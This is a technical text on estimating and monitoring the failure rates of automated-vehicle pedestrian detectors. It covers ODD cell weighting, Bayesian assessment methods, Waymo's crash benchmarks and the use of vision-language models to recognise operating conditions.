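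Pai would also include abnormal inputs in the distribution. He attributes a model's failure on a disturbed image to an inadequate definition of the ODD and its input distribution. On this view, images from a muddy lens need a probability like any other input, and a separate robustness test can't replace it.

He concedes that engineers may not know the joint distribution exactly. They instead estimate the error rate from test data, which he requires them to sample from a representative joint distribution. The developer now knows exactly what the sample has to represent, but still has to find the streets, nights and lenses that will make the recording campaign representative.

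### Learning the operating conditions from samples

Recorded data can also replace the expert who sets the limits. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, at the German Aerospace Center, construct an ODD from records of past operation. Each record is a point with one coordinate per parameter. Their program merges records that are the same to within the resolution of the instruments, and then centres a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i$ on each remaining point $x_i$. The function is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The program combines all $N$ functions into an affinity:

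$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

A condition $x$ has a high affinity if it is close to at least one record, or moderately close to several. It belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold $\zeta$. The bells are wide enough to bridge the gaps between distinct records that lie close together, and narrow around isolated records. If the developer also has examples of conditions that must stay outside the ODD, the program narrows the nearby bells until the affinity of those conditions is low enough.

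The affinity does not measure how often a condition occurs, although it comes from data and lies between 0 and 1. At each retained record, that record's own function is 1, so one factor of the product is 0 and the affinity is exactly 1. If the shuttle's log contained a particular wet night once and a particular dry noon 10,000 times, both would have an affinity of 1. Christensen and colleagues deliberately keep the visit counts as evidence of coverage, but the counts "do not affect the ODD geometry". The output is a boundary, like a hand-written ODD, so in probability terms the method estimates the support of the distribution.

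Frequencies do influence where the boundary runs. The program sets $\zeta$ using records it held back from merging, so that a future record from inside the ODD has at most a chosen probability, say 10%, of falling outside the boundary. This guarantee is an average over the whole mix. The boundary could exclude every new wet night in fleet A, where wet nights are 3% of encounters, and still meet the 10% limit, but it couldn't in fleet B, where they are 15%. To detect this, the operator would have to check the exclusions separately for each cell.

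Christensen and colleagues tested the method on flight data for two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 records for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part. More than 99% of the test points that the method placed inside the boundary were inside the ODD, according to an independent definition. But with the 10% setting, the method recognised only 59% of the points in the vertical ODD and 46% in the horizontal one, because the records did not cover large parts of either. Similarly, if a shuttle's log contained no rain above 3 mm/h, the method would exclude heavier rain that the ODD permits.

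The method is good at leaving holes where they belong. In one test, Christensen and colleagues cut a region out of the flight data and checked how many of its points the result included. The convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the records, wrongly included 55% of them. The new method included 4%, and 0.6% when given examples from the excluded region.

All of these inputs were short lists of parameters. The results were already fragile in an artificial test with five parameters and sparse data, where the overlap between the learned region and the true one (their intersection divided by their union) was at most 3% with the default width of the bells and up to 59% with another width. The method can't be expected to work on raw images, which contain millions of numbers. Christensen and colleagues point out that the region reflects where data are dense and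 doesn't show where operation is safe. For example, a dangerous junction that the shuttle passes every day would be well inside the region.

### Weighting small regions of the input space

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, put the weights on the inputs themselves. They divide the space of all possible inputs into $m$ small regions. They call these cells too, but each is a small range of pixel values, with no reference to roads or weather. For region $i$, $Op_i$ is the probability that the next input falls into it, and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the model misclassifies an input from it. The overall probability of misclassification is

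$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

This is the same sum as for the shuttle's four cells, but over a much finer division. If it could be done for the shuttle's camera, images with glare would fall into different regions from images without it, even if nobody had thought of glare beforehand.

Finding $\lambda_i$ requires the correct labels for inputs that no person has labelled. Zhao and colleagues use an observation from earlier research that, in real image collections, images of different classes differ by at least some minimum distance. If the regions are smaller than that distance, every input in a region should have the same correct label, so one labelled image is enough for the whole region. For a region without any labelled image, they take a majority vote of the model's predictions, which assumes that the model is mostly right there. If a region contains images with different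 labels, they count everything in it as misclassified.

They then estimate each $Op_i$ by smoothing the recorded data into a continuous density. They estimate each $\lambda_i$ by testing random inputs from the region, assuming that all inputs in the region are equally likely. The first data sets were points in a square, and one of them came from a challenge by Siemens Mobility. The other two were the image collections MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes).

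| Data | Error on the test set | Average over regions, unweighted | Weighted estimate of $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

Weighting changes the estimate substantially in some rows and hardly at all in others. In the Siemens data, the model makes most of its mistakes near the border between the classes, where the points are also densest, so weighting raises the estimate by almost two thirds. For MNIST, weighting cuts the estimate to about a third of its unweighted value.

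For CIFAR10, the estimated error is 23%, compared with 9% on the test set. The estimate is higher because the method tests each image together with many slightly altered versions of it, and this model often fails on the altered ones. The error rate a user would see depends on how often such alterations occur in use. The method doesn't measure this, and instead assumes that all inputs in a region are equally likely. A real camera, however, produces changes in lighting far more often than most random patterns of altered pixels. Zhao and colleagues list the actual distribution of inputs within a region among the problems they haven't solved.

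The confidence bounds for the points also need checking. For the Siemens data, the results table gives a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899 at 97.5% confidence. The paper's formula, which uses the square root of the variance, would give a bound of about 0.009. Either the variance column contains standard deviations or the bound is much too low.

The full procedure is impossible for images because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each MNIST image into 8 numbers and each CIFAR10 image into 16. They divided this compressed space into regions, estimated the frequency of each, and tested the classifier on altered images in the original pixel space. They tested only the most frequent regions, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR10. At the reported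 times per region, testing them one after another would take about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR10.

For the untested regions, they suggest covering, say, 99% of the probability and counting the rest as misclassified. That would be too cautious for the shuttle, because the remaining 1% would count as 10 failures in 1,000 inputs, nearly twice fleet B's entire miss rate. The compression is also a risk, since a code of 16 numbers might preserve "street at night" but lose the pedestrian's coat.

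The model also assumes that the recorded data follow the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues admit that this is often untrue, since developers usually collect training data in balanced proportions. Smoothing the recordings from the ten-hour campaign would reproduce the campaign's profile, including its 12% share of wet nights. But estimating the profile doesn't require labels, so an operator could use raw images from the shuttles in service, which are much cheaper than labelled images.

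These are results from 2021 on tiny images. The shuttle's camera delivers about 2,000 times as many numbers per image as CIFAR10 has. The same group soon revised the method for images. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, no longer test the most frequent regions. They place a small region around each recorded image, pick $k$ of these at random and calculate a weighted average:

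$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the estimated frequency of region $i$. Because the selection is random, one can also calculate a variance for images, which the first version left out. This variance covers only the uncertainty from the selection. Dong and colleagues treat the errors in the estimated frequencies and misclassification rates as negligible.

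The weights in this version appear to count frequency twice. If the recorded images already follow the operational profile, as the model assumes, common conditions are already common among the $k$ regions before weighting. For comparison, reweighting a random sample of fleet A's encounters by the weight of each encounter's cell would give a miss rate of 1.2 in 1,000 instead of 2.35. The weights would be right if the recordings were spread evenly over the possible inputs.

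Dong and colleagues also applied their methods to simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. Pai mentions a later alternative from 2024, in which Scheerer, Take and Klamroth use conformal prediction to derive lower bounds on a network's reliability. Conformal prediction sets thresholds from held-back data, much as Christensen and colleagues do for their boundary.

Both versions of the regional method are for classifiers, which give one label per input. A pedestrian detector returns a list of objects with positions, and two images that differ by a few pixels can have different correct lists because the pedestrian has taken a step. Developers would have to redefine the regions and the correct answers before applying the method to the shuttle. A developer who needs a miss rate this year would do better to use the available computing time to test more wet nights, on streets drawn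 at random.

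## Computing a failure-rate claim from cells and test results

Suppose the shuttle's developer runs the equal test, with 1,000 encounters in each of the four cells, and finds 1, 3, 5 and 20 misses (all shuttle figures in this section are illustrative). Let $w_c$ be the weight of cell $c$, $n_c$ the number of encounters tested there and $\hat{m}_c$ the share that the detector missed. The estimated miss rate in service and its standard error are

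$$\hat{m} = \sum_c w_c\,\hat{m}_c, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_c w_c^2\,\frac{\hat{m}_c\,(1-\hat{m}_c)}{n_c}}$$

The standard error describes how much the estimate would vary if the developer repeated the test with new encounters. Roughly two times in three, the estimate falls within one standard error of the true rate. These are the results per 1,000 encounters for two ways of dividing up 4,000 tests, assuming the same miss rates in both:

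| Test | Estimate for fleet A | Estimate for fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 encounters in every cell | 2.35 ± 0.80 | 5.55 ± 1.11 |
| Fleet A's proportions | 2.35 ± 0.76 | 5.55 ± 2.26 |

For fleet A, both tests are about equally precise, and neither can distinguish a rate of 2 in 1,000 from 3 in 1,000. For fleet B, the second test is much less precise because it includes only 120 encounters on wet nights, which are 15% of that fleet's service. Dividing 4,000 tests in proportion to $w_c\sqrt{m_c(1-m_c)}$ gives the most precise estimate for fleet A. This puts 51% of the tests on dry days and 10% on wet nights, and lowers the standard error to 0.68. The developer has to guess the miss rates beforehand to calculate these shares, but a rough guess is enough.

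The formula treats the weights as known. If the operator of fleet A estimated them by counting 4,000 encounters in 100 hours of service, chance variation in the count would add an error of only about 0.05 in 1,000. This figure is probably too low, because the eight wet-night hours may all have come from two evenings. The standard error also does not include any error from using weights from the wrong town.

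### When a test finds no misses

If the detector misses nobody in a cell, the formula gives that cell a standard error of 0, as if the developer knew its miss rate exactly. A different calculation is needed. If the true miss rate is $m$, the probability of getting through $n$ independent encounters without a miss is $(1-m)^n$. The developer can claim a rate below $m$ with 95% confidence once this probability is no more than 5%:

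$$(1-m)^n \le 0.05$$

For a rate of 1 in 1,000, $n$ has to be at least 2,995. A detector that missed at least 1 pedestrian in 1,000 would pass such a test at most one time in 20. For other small rates, the upper limit is close to $3/n$, so 300 encounters without a miss support a claim that the miss rate is at most 1 in 100.

The time this takes depends on the cell. Fleet A meets 50 pedestrians an hour on dry days, so 3,000 encounters take 60 hours of driving. On wet nights it meets 15 an hour, so they take 200 hours. Since only 8% of its service hours are wet nights, the operator would need 2,500 hours of ordinary service to get those 200 hours. The shuttle's detector would also fail, because at 20 misses in 1,000 it would miss about 60 pedestrians in 3,000 encounters.

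A smaller sample can be misleading, because the same detector has a 9% chance of getting through 120 wet-night encounters without a miss. After such a run, the 95% upper limit is 24.7 misses in 1,000. Multiplying this by the cell's weight gives a contribution from wet nights of up to 0.74 misses per 1,000 encounters in fleet A and 3.7 in fleet B. If the developer hasn't tested the cell at all, it could contribute up to 30 in fleet A, because the detector might miss everybody on wet nights. A rare cell therefore needs less evidence than a common one if the claim is about the average. If the claim is that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 in every cell, all cells need the same number of tests, however rare they are.

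That second claim becomes harder to support with more cells. Four limits that each hold with 95% confidence hold together with about 81% confidence. To be 95% sure of all four, the developer can use 98.75% for each, which raises the required number of tests without a miss from 2,995 to 4,380 per cell.

### Counting miles without dividing them

A developer can avoid the problem of rare cells by not using cells. Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, did this for whole vehicles in *Driving to Safety* (2016), treating all miles alike. They asked how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers.

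The calculation is the same as for the detector, with miles in place of encounters. American roads had 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles in 2018, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). To show with 95% confidence that its own rate is lower, a fleet would need to drive 265 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the fleet would need to drive 420 million miles in total.

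Researchers took such figures as proof that road testing alone can't show an automated vehicle to be safe. The distance is now within reach, since the robotaxi operator Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, according to *Safety Impact*, the page where it publishes its crash rates. But such a total supports the calculation only if no deaths occurred and the accident rate stayed the same. The rate may have changed if the company improves its software every few months, because it drove many of those miles with a system it no longer uses.

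Counting undivided miles has a major advantage because the miles, like any random sample of service, already contain images and conditions in the right proportions. Nobody has to list attributes, estimate weights or define cell boundaries. An operator needs only the overall rate if the vehicle's future use resembles its past use. For fleet A, a random sample of 4,000 encounters from service would estimate that rate with a standard error of about 0.76 in 1,000, which is as precise as the test with cells in the right proportions.

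The failure-rate claim depends on that resemblance, which is plausible for a large fleet that has been running in the same cities for years. It is much less plausible for a shuttle that has finished its trials and is about to start service, because engineers choose where and when to run a trial.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Before a vehicle drives its first mile, its developer usually has some evidence about it from simulation, inspections and earlier models. Bayesian inference can take this evidence into account. An assessor expresses their beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. However, few people could justify a whole distribution. An engineer may have good reasons to be 90% sure that the rate is below some limit, but none for any particular shape of the curve.

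Conservative Bayesian inference asks only for the beliefs that the assessor can defend. It then considers every prior that agrees with them and reports the lowest confidence that any of these priors would give. Say the assessor is sure with probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $\epsilon$, and wants to claim that it is at most some higher limit $b$. The least favourable prior has only two points. It puts the probability $\theta$ at $\epsilon$, the worst rate that fits the belief. It puts the rest just above $b$, because among the rates that would make the claim false, this one is the most likely to produce a clean record. After $n$ tests without a failure, the assessor's confidence in the claim is then at least

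$$\frac{\theta\,(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)\,(1-b)^n}$$

This follows from the theorems of Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*.

An assessor might be 90% sure that a detector better than the shuttle's misses at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in some cell. The formula then requires 830 encounters without a miss to reach 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, compared with 2,995 in the calculation without prior beliefs. If the assessor is only 50% sure, the formula requires 3,270. The two kinds of confidence aren't quite the same, because the calculation without prior beliefs limits how often such a test would mislead people, while the formula gives a probability that the claim is true.

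The method can't help if $b$ equals $\epsilon$, because the powers in the formula then cancel and the guaranteed confidence stays at $\theta$ however long the clean record is. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 is still guaranteed only 90% confidence after a million encounters without a miss. The true rate could be slightly above the limit, and no one can use a clean record to distinguish that from a rate exactly at the limit.

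### Popov's model with weights and rates

Conservative Bayesian inference still usually counts all miles alike. Popov (2026), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects to this and instead divides the ODD into operating conditions, like the shuttle's cells. The overall accident rate per mile is again a weighted sum of the rates in each condition. His model adds uncertainty about both the weights and the rates, and the assessor updates beliefs about both from driving data.

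He uses a Dirichlet distribution for the weights, with one number per cell that works like a count of earlier miles. If the numbers are 10, 10, 40, 30 and 10, the expected weights are 10%, 10%, 40%, 30% and 10%. He then adds new miles in each cell to that cell's number.

The accident rate in each cell has a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and a mean of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. After $N$ miles with $r$ accidents in that cell, $\alpha$ becomes $\alpha + r$ and $\beta$ becomes $\beta + N - r$, so each mile driven there without an accident lowers the mean.

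In Popov's example, the rates start at Beta(2, 299), (2, 800), (2, 1500), (2, 1000) and (1, 400). A fleet of five vehicles then drives 500 miles without an accident. The overall means below aren't printed in his paper but follow from his numbers:

| Condition | New miles | Weight before | Weight after | Accidents per 1,000 miles before | Accidents per 1,000 miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
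| 1 | 127 | 10.0% | 22.8% | 6.64 | 4.67 |
| 2 | 123 | 10.0% | 22.2% | 2.49 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 109 | 40.0% | 24.8% | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 76 | 30.0% | 17.7% | 2.00 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 65 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 2.49 | 2.15 |
| Overall | 500 | 100% | 100% | 2.29 | 2.45 |

The expected accident rate rises from 2.29 to 2.45 per 1,000 miles, even though no accident happened and the rate fell in every condition. It rises because the fleet drove far more in the first condition, the most dangerous one, than the assessor had expected. Updating only the rates for each condition would have lowered the overall rate to 1.95 per 1,000 miles, and updating only the weights would have raised it to 3.06.

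A model that doesn't divide the miles by condition can't show this. With the original weights treated as known, it gives about 2.02 accidents per 1,000 miles after the same drive. In that model, 500 miles without an accident affect the rates almost as much as 50, 50, 200, 150 and 50 such miles in the five conditions, the mix the assessor expected. The model in effect counts about 200 miles in the third condition, though the fleet drove only 109 there. The two approaches would nearly agree if the fleet had driven the expected mix.

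The rise depends on how confident the assessor was in the original weights. Dirichlet parameters that sum to 100 count only as much as 100 miles of driving, so 500 new miles outweigh them. If the same proportions had come from 10,000 earlier miles, the new drive would have lowered the overall rate to 1.98.

Also, adding the 500 miles to the weights makes sense only if they are a sample of future service. If the company sent its cars into the first condition to learn more about it, the miles are evidence about the accident rate there but not about how often customers will drive in it. In the shuttle's equal test, the update would pull the weight of wet nights towards 25% simply because the developer tested them thoroughly. The developer should use test drives to update the rates and service logs to update the weights.

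Popov's equations allow for this because the two updates are separate steps. In a companion paper, *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025), he estimates each vehicle's weights from its own trips and the accident rates from the whole fleet. With the numbers above, the vehicle that drove 7 of its 100 miles in the first condition has an expected rate of 1.89 accidents per 1,000 miles, and the one that drove 45 miles there has 2.57. Sharing the rates matters because estimating them from a single car's data would take far too long.

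When a vehicle moves to another town, the developer can replace the cell weights and run more tests only in cells that have too few test results for their new weights.

### What the model assumes

Popov himself calls all these examples contrived. An overall rate of 0.00229 means an accident every 436 miles, about a thousand times the police-recorded crash rate on American roads. He had hoped to try the method on real data, but the accident databases he examined in the United States, Britain and Germany weren't detailed enough.

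One of the model's assumptions is that every mile within a condition has the same risk. This is false for the shuttle's wet nights because the glare varies, so the model can be just as wrong about that cell as a model that doesn't divide miles by condition.

Popov also assumes that the accident rates in different conditions are independent, so the assessor would learn nothing about wet roads from 100,000 accident-free miles on dry ones. He doubts this himself, because the same software fault can cause accidents in several conditions. The assumption is hard to believe for a detector, because the same network processes the images in all four cells. If it regularly fails to detect people in wheelchairs by day, it will probably fail to detect them at night.

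Popov mentions copulas as one mathematical way to include such links, but someone would have to specify how strong each link is, and he leaves that to future work. The assumption affects rare cells most, because they have few tests of their own and could benefit from what the developer has learned in other cells. It can also make the overall rate look more certain than it is, because if the rates in several cells are all higher than expected for a common reason, the errors add up instead of partly cancelling out.

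### Which method is more cautious?

Popov compared his model with conservative Bayesian inference on the same 500 miles without an accident. For three limits, this is how confident each method is that the overall accident rate doesn't exceed the limit:

| Limit per 1,000 miles | Before the drive | Undivided miles, full prior | Conservative method, as published | Popov's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
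| 1 | 2.8% | 5.4% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 41.2% | 56.0% | 53.6% | 36.1% |
| 3 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 92.6% | 76.3% |

The "conservative" method is more confident than his model in every row, so he concludes that it is less conservative than its name implies. However, the last two rows seem to contain a mistake. In the last row, the conservative method is more confident than the ordinary calculation with undivided miles. This is impossible by definition, because the conservative method reports the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with the same beliefs would give, and the full prior used in the ordinary calculation is one of those priors.

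One can reproduce the published 92.6% by starting with an 82.1% probability that the rate is at most 3 and placing all of that probability at a rate of 1. The least favourable prior would place it at 3. The guaranteed confidence is then 82.1%, the same as before the drive. For a limit of 2, it is 41.2%. These corrected values are still higher than those of Popov's model, though only by about five percentage points, so his main point holds.

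The comparison is reversed if two accidents happen in the 500 miles. The conservative method's confidence in a limit of 1 per 1,000 miles drops to about one in a million, compared with 2.2% in Popov's model. His example allows for accident rates as low as 1 in 100,000 miles. Under the least favourable prior, a good vehicle now has this lowest rate, which makes two accidents in 500 miles almost impossible. In a keynote talk in April 2026, Popov described the method as "massively conservative" in this case and too brittle to be useful in practice. The rest of his comparison needs checking, because his table shows exactly the same confidence after two accidents as after none for the ordinary calculation with undivided miles.

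Salako and Muhammad reply that the conservative method would have stayed conservative if it had included the operating conditions. Its guarantee applies only among priors that use the same evidence and statistical model. Popov's model uses the miles in each condition, while the conservative method used only the total, so the guarantee did not apply to comparing the two.

This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but choosing the most pessimistic prior still doesn't protect an operator who has discarded the information about where the miles came from, and that matters most to someone judging a claim. The defence also doesn't show how to find the least favourable prior for a real ODD with many cells, which would need defensible beliefs about every weight and rate.

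### Failures without details

The same problem can arise with records of failures. Salako and Muhammad study a safety monitor that checks what an automated vehicle plans to do and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. They ask how a claim about the monitor's total failure rate is affected if the log records only that it failed, not how.

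Their assessor starts out 90% sure that the monitor fails in at most about 1 in 9 billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in a slightly higher limit. As long as no failure occurs, the assessor needs the same number of decisions whether or not the log records each failure's type, because there are no types to record.

Then the monitor fails once, after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the log doesn't record the type of failure, around 10 billion further correct decisions restore the assessor's confidence to 95%. If the log does record the type, about 10 trillion are needed. At an illustrative rate of ten decisions a second per car, a fleet of 1,000 cars would take 12 days to make 10 billion decisions and 32 years to make 10 trillion.

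Better information makes the claim much harder to support because the assessor was sure only about the total failure rate. That belief is compatible with a good monitor that sometimes raises false alarms but almost never misses a danger. If the one failure is a missed danger, it is strong evidence that the monitor isn't that good. An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed can't draw this conclusion and regains confidence too soon.

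The figure of 10 trillion applies if the assessor can also show that each type of failure has a probability of at least $10^{-15}$. Without these lower limits, a good monitor might be one that never misses a danger, so a single missed danger reduces the guaranteed confidence to 0, and no number of correct decisions can raise it again.

For logs that lack the detail, Salako and Muhammad propose that the assessor calculate the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest. Two failures of unknown type could be two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each. An operator whose log lists two missed pedestrians without the weather could do something similar with the four cells, though recording the weather would probably cost less.

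Their calculations also show that a clean record can become less convincing as it gets longer. The calculations so far assumed that each decision was independent of the others. If the assessor allows for some chance that it isn't, confidence first rises with the number of correct decisions but eventually falls towards 0, because a very long run without failures also fits an unreliable monitor in a long easy stretch. For the shuttle, this stretch could be a dry summer, and another month of the same weather would do little to rule out an unreliable monitor.

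The numbers come from theorems and an invented scenario, not from fleet data. Salako and Muhammad don't convert failures per decision into accidents per mile, and their results apply only until the software or the operating environment changes significantly. But the results show that the level of detail in a log can matter more than its length.

### Human crash rates on the robotaxis' streets

Operators already use weights in published safety claims, though in a simpler form than Popov's model. Waymo compares the crash rates of its robotaxis with those of human drivers, adjusting the human rate to the places where its robotaxis drive. A national average would be a poor benchmark because robotaxis drive mainly in cities, where crashes are more common.

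Waymo takes police-reported crashes and mileage from the counties it serves, leaving out motorways and any vehicles other than passenger cars. Within each county, the human crash rate varies from area to area, and denser areas generally have higher rates. The company weights these areas by how many miles its own cars drive in each. These are crashes with any reported injury, per million miles, up to June 2026:

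| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo | Adjusted human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

The bottom row is the weighted estimate from the start of this section, treating each city as a cell. Multiplying each city's benchmark by its share of the miles and adding the results gives a combined benchmark of 3.77. On these figures, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

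The 82% reduction depends on how Waymo's miles were divided among cities. The reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. If Waymo had driven 40 million of its San Francisco miles in Los Angeles instead, with the same rates in each city, the overall reduction would have been 78%, even though its cars were no worse.

Location is the only condition that Waymo adjusts for in this way. Waymo acknowledges that human crash rates are generally higher late at night than by day, but the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages that don't show how many miles people drive at night. If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving late at night than other cars, the benchmark is too low and the comparison makes them look worse than it should, while a smaller share has the opposite effect. The same problem applies to rain, although cars in the same city at least share the same weather.

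Waymo also corrects the human crash rate for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. If this means dividing by 0.68, the benchmark without the correction would be 2.56 and the reduction would be 74%. The correction is reasonable because operators of automated vehicles have to report even minor crashes, but the 32% is a national estimate and may not fit each city.

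These are the company's own figures, but outsiders can check much of the calculation because the crash reports come from a federal reporting scheme and the company publishes its mileage by area. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes the method and covers the first 56.7 million miles.

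Insurance claims are another kind of benchmark. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared the company's liability claims with those of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an early version of this work used a human benchmark calibrated by postal code. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. The reductions were similar, at 86% and 90%, when the comparison included only people driving recent cars with modern assistance systems.

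Researchers can't compute a failure rate for an operator that keeps its mileage secret. They can compare only what kinds of crashes occur, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does for driverless vehicles. They might find that a smaller share of a fleet's crashes happen at junctions, but they can't tell whether the fleet has fewer crashes at junctions or more crashes elsewhere.

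## Checking in service that the ODD still stands for the inputs

A failure rate measured in tests applies to the shuttle only while conditions in service resemble those the developer assumed. The several ways to check this are easy to confuse because "outside the ODD" and "out of distribution" sound alike.

An ODD check tests whether the current conditions are inside the ODD, and an image check tests whether the current image resembles the detector's training data. An image that doesn't is an out-of-distribution input, whether or not the shuttle is inside its ODD. Both checks can run many times a second. A frequency check compares how often each cell occurs in service with the weights used in the claim, which requires weeks or months of logs.

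The first two can disagree, as these examples for the shuttle show:

| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | A pedestrian at the kerb of a dry street at noon | Rain at 6 mm/h, which the ODD allows but the training recordings never included |
| Outside the ODD | A frozen street that looks like a wet one | Heavy snowfall |

On the frozen street, an image check would raise no alarm because the detector was trained on similar images. It may well detect every pedestrian, but the shuttle can't brake in time. In the rain, an ODD check would pass because every statement in the specification is true, even though the images are unlike any in the detector's training data.

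Neither of these checks would detect an increase in how often fleet A meets people on wet nights. Every encounter could be inside the ODD and look familiar, and the overall miss rate would still rise. A frequency check can detect the increase, but it works too slowly to stop a shuttle on an icy street.

None of the checks identifies individual misses. On dry days, the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 even in familiar conditions inside the ODD, and it may handle many unfamiliar images correctly.

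### Measuring the conditions

An ODD monitor collects a current value for each attribute, which together describe the current operational domain, and compares these values with the specification. The shuttle's monitor could get its values from these sources:

| Attribute | Possible source | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Road type, speed limit | Map and position | The council changes the limit before the map company does |
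| Rainfall | Windscreen sensor, weather service | The sensor reacts to drops on glass, and the service reports on a wide area |
| Road surface | Camera, thermometer | Ice can look like water |
| Day or night | Clock and position | Very little |
| Traffic agents | The detector | The monitor can't know about a road user the detector misses |
| Shuttle's own speed | Wheel sensors | Very little |

The developer has to leave a margin for measurement error. If the true rainfall can be up to 20% above the reading, the shuttle has to stop at a reading of 6.3 mm/h to be sure of staying below its limit of 7.6 mm/h (illustrative figures). It will therefore sometimes stop in rain that its ODD allows.

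A monitor built row by row from the shuttle's specification would also not check for fog, because the specification excludes fog only by not listing it. The developer therefore has to go through the whole taxonomy and find a source of information about everything the ODD excludes. Training a separate detector for each item would take a lot of work.

### Reading attributes from images

In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid that work by using vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in text. The researchers, mostly at Volkswagen and companies that develop automated driving, wanted to know whether these models can recognise ODD attributes without training for the task.

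Ünal and colleagues collected 10 photographs for each of 232 concepts, 2,320 in all. The concepts came partly from ISO 34503 and included 96 kinds of scenery, 55 road markings, 27 signs and 12 weather conditions. The other 42 were conditions that can cause trouble, such as signs that are hard to read. They left out pedestrians and vehicles because specialised detectors for them already exist.

Ünal and colleagues first tried different instructions on one model, GPT-4o. When given all 232 concepts in a single list, it named the right one for 40% of the images. Using five separate sets of instructions, each for an "expert" in one group of concepts, raised this to 59%, and adding detailed reasoning steps raised it to 73%. The worst method, which scored 22%, had the model identify the type of road first and then choose only from labels that fit it. They explain that errors in the first step carried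 over into the second.

They then gave the best instructions to four models and tested them again on Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street photographs whose categories are fewer and more common. Recall is the share of the conditions present that a model names, and precision is the share of the conditions it names that are present.

| Model | Recall, 232 concepts | Recall, weather only | Recall, Mapillary | Precision, Mapillary |
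|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

Ünal and colleagues conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a model to serve as a vehicle's only ODD sensor. They recommend such models for work that people can check afterwards, such as auditing a route before service begins. The shuttle's developer could run video of the route through such a model and review everything it flags.

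Even 0.73 is probably optimistic for a shuttle. Ünal and colleagues chose photographs that show each concept clearly, most of them taken by day, so the results are weak evidence about wet nights. They also selected the instructions using the same 2,320 images they then used to compare the models. The weather scores come from only 120 images, so the gap between Maverick and Gemini amounts to about ten photographs. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, though, and newer ones may do better.

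False alarms matter too, because they can make a vehicle stop for no reason, which the researchers warn is dangerous in dense traffic. Each of the 2,320 images has only one label, so the researchers could measure precision only on Mapillary, where 18% of the elements GPT-4o reported weren't there.

### Recognising unfamiliar images

An image check could use the confidence figure that a detector attaches to each object it lists, but Abrecht and colleagues point out that these figures are typically poorly calibrated, so objects reported with 90% confidence may be real much less than 90% of the time. Developers can correct the figures using test data, but the correction is less accurate on images unlike the training data, which are the ones an image check has to find. The detector also gives no confidence figure for a pedestrian it misses entirely.

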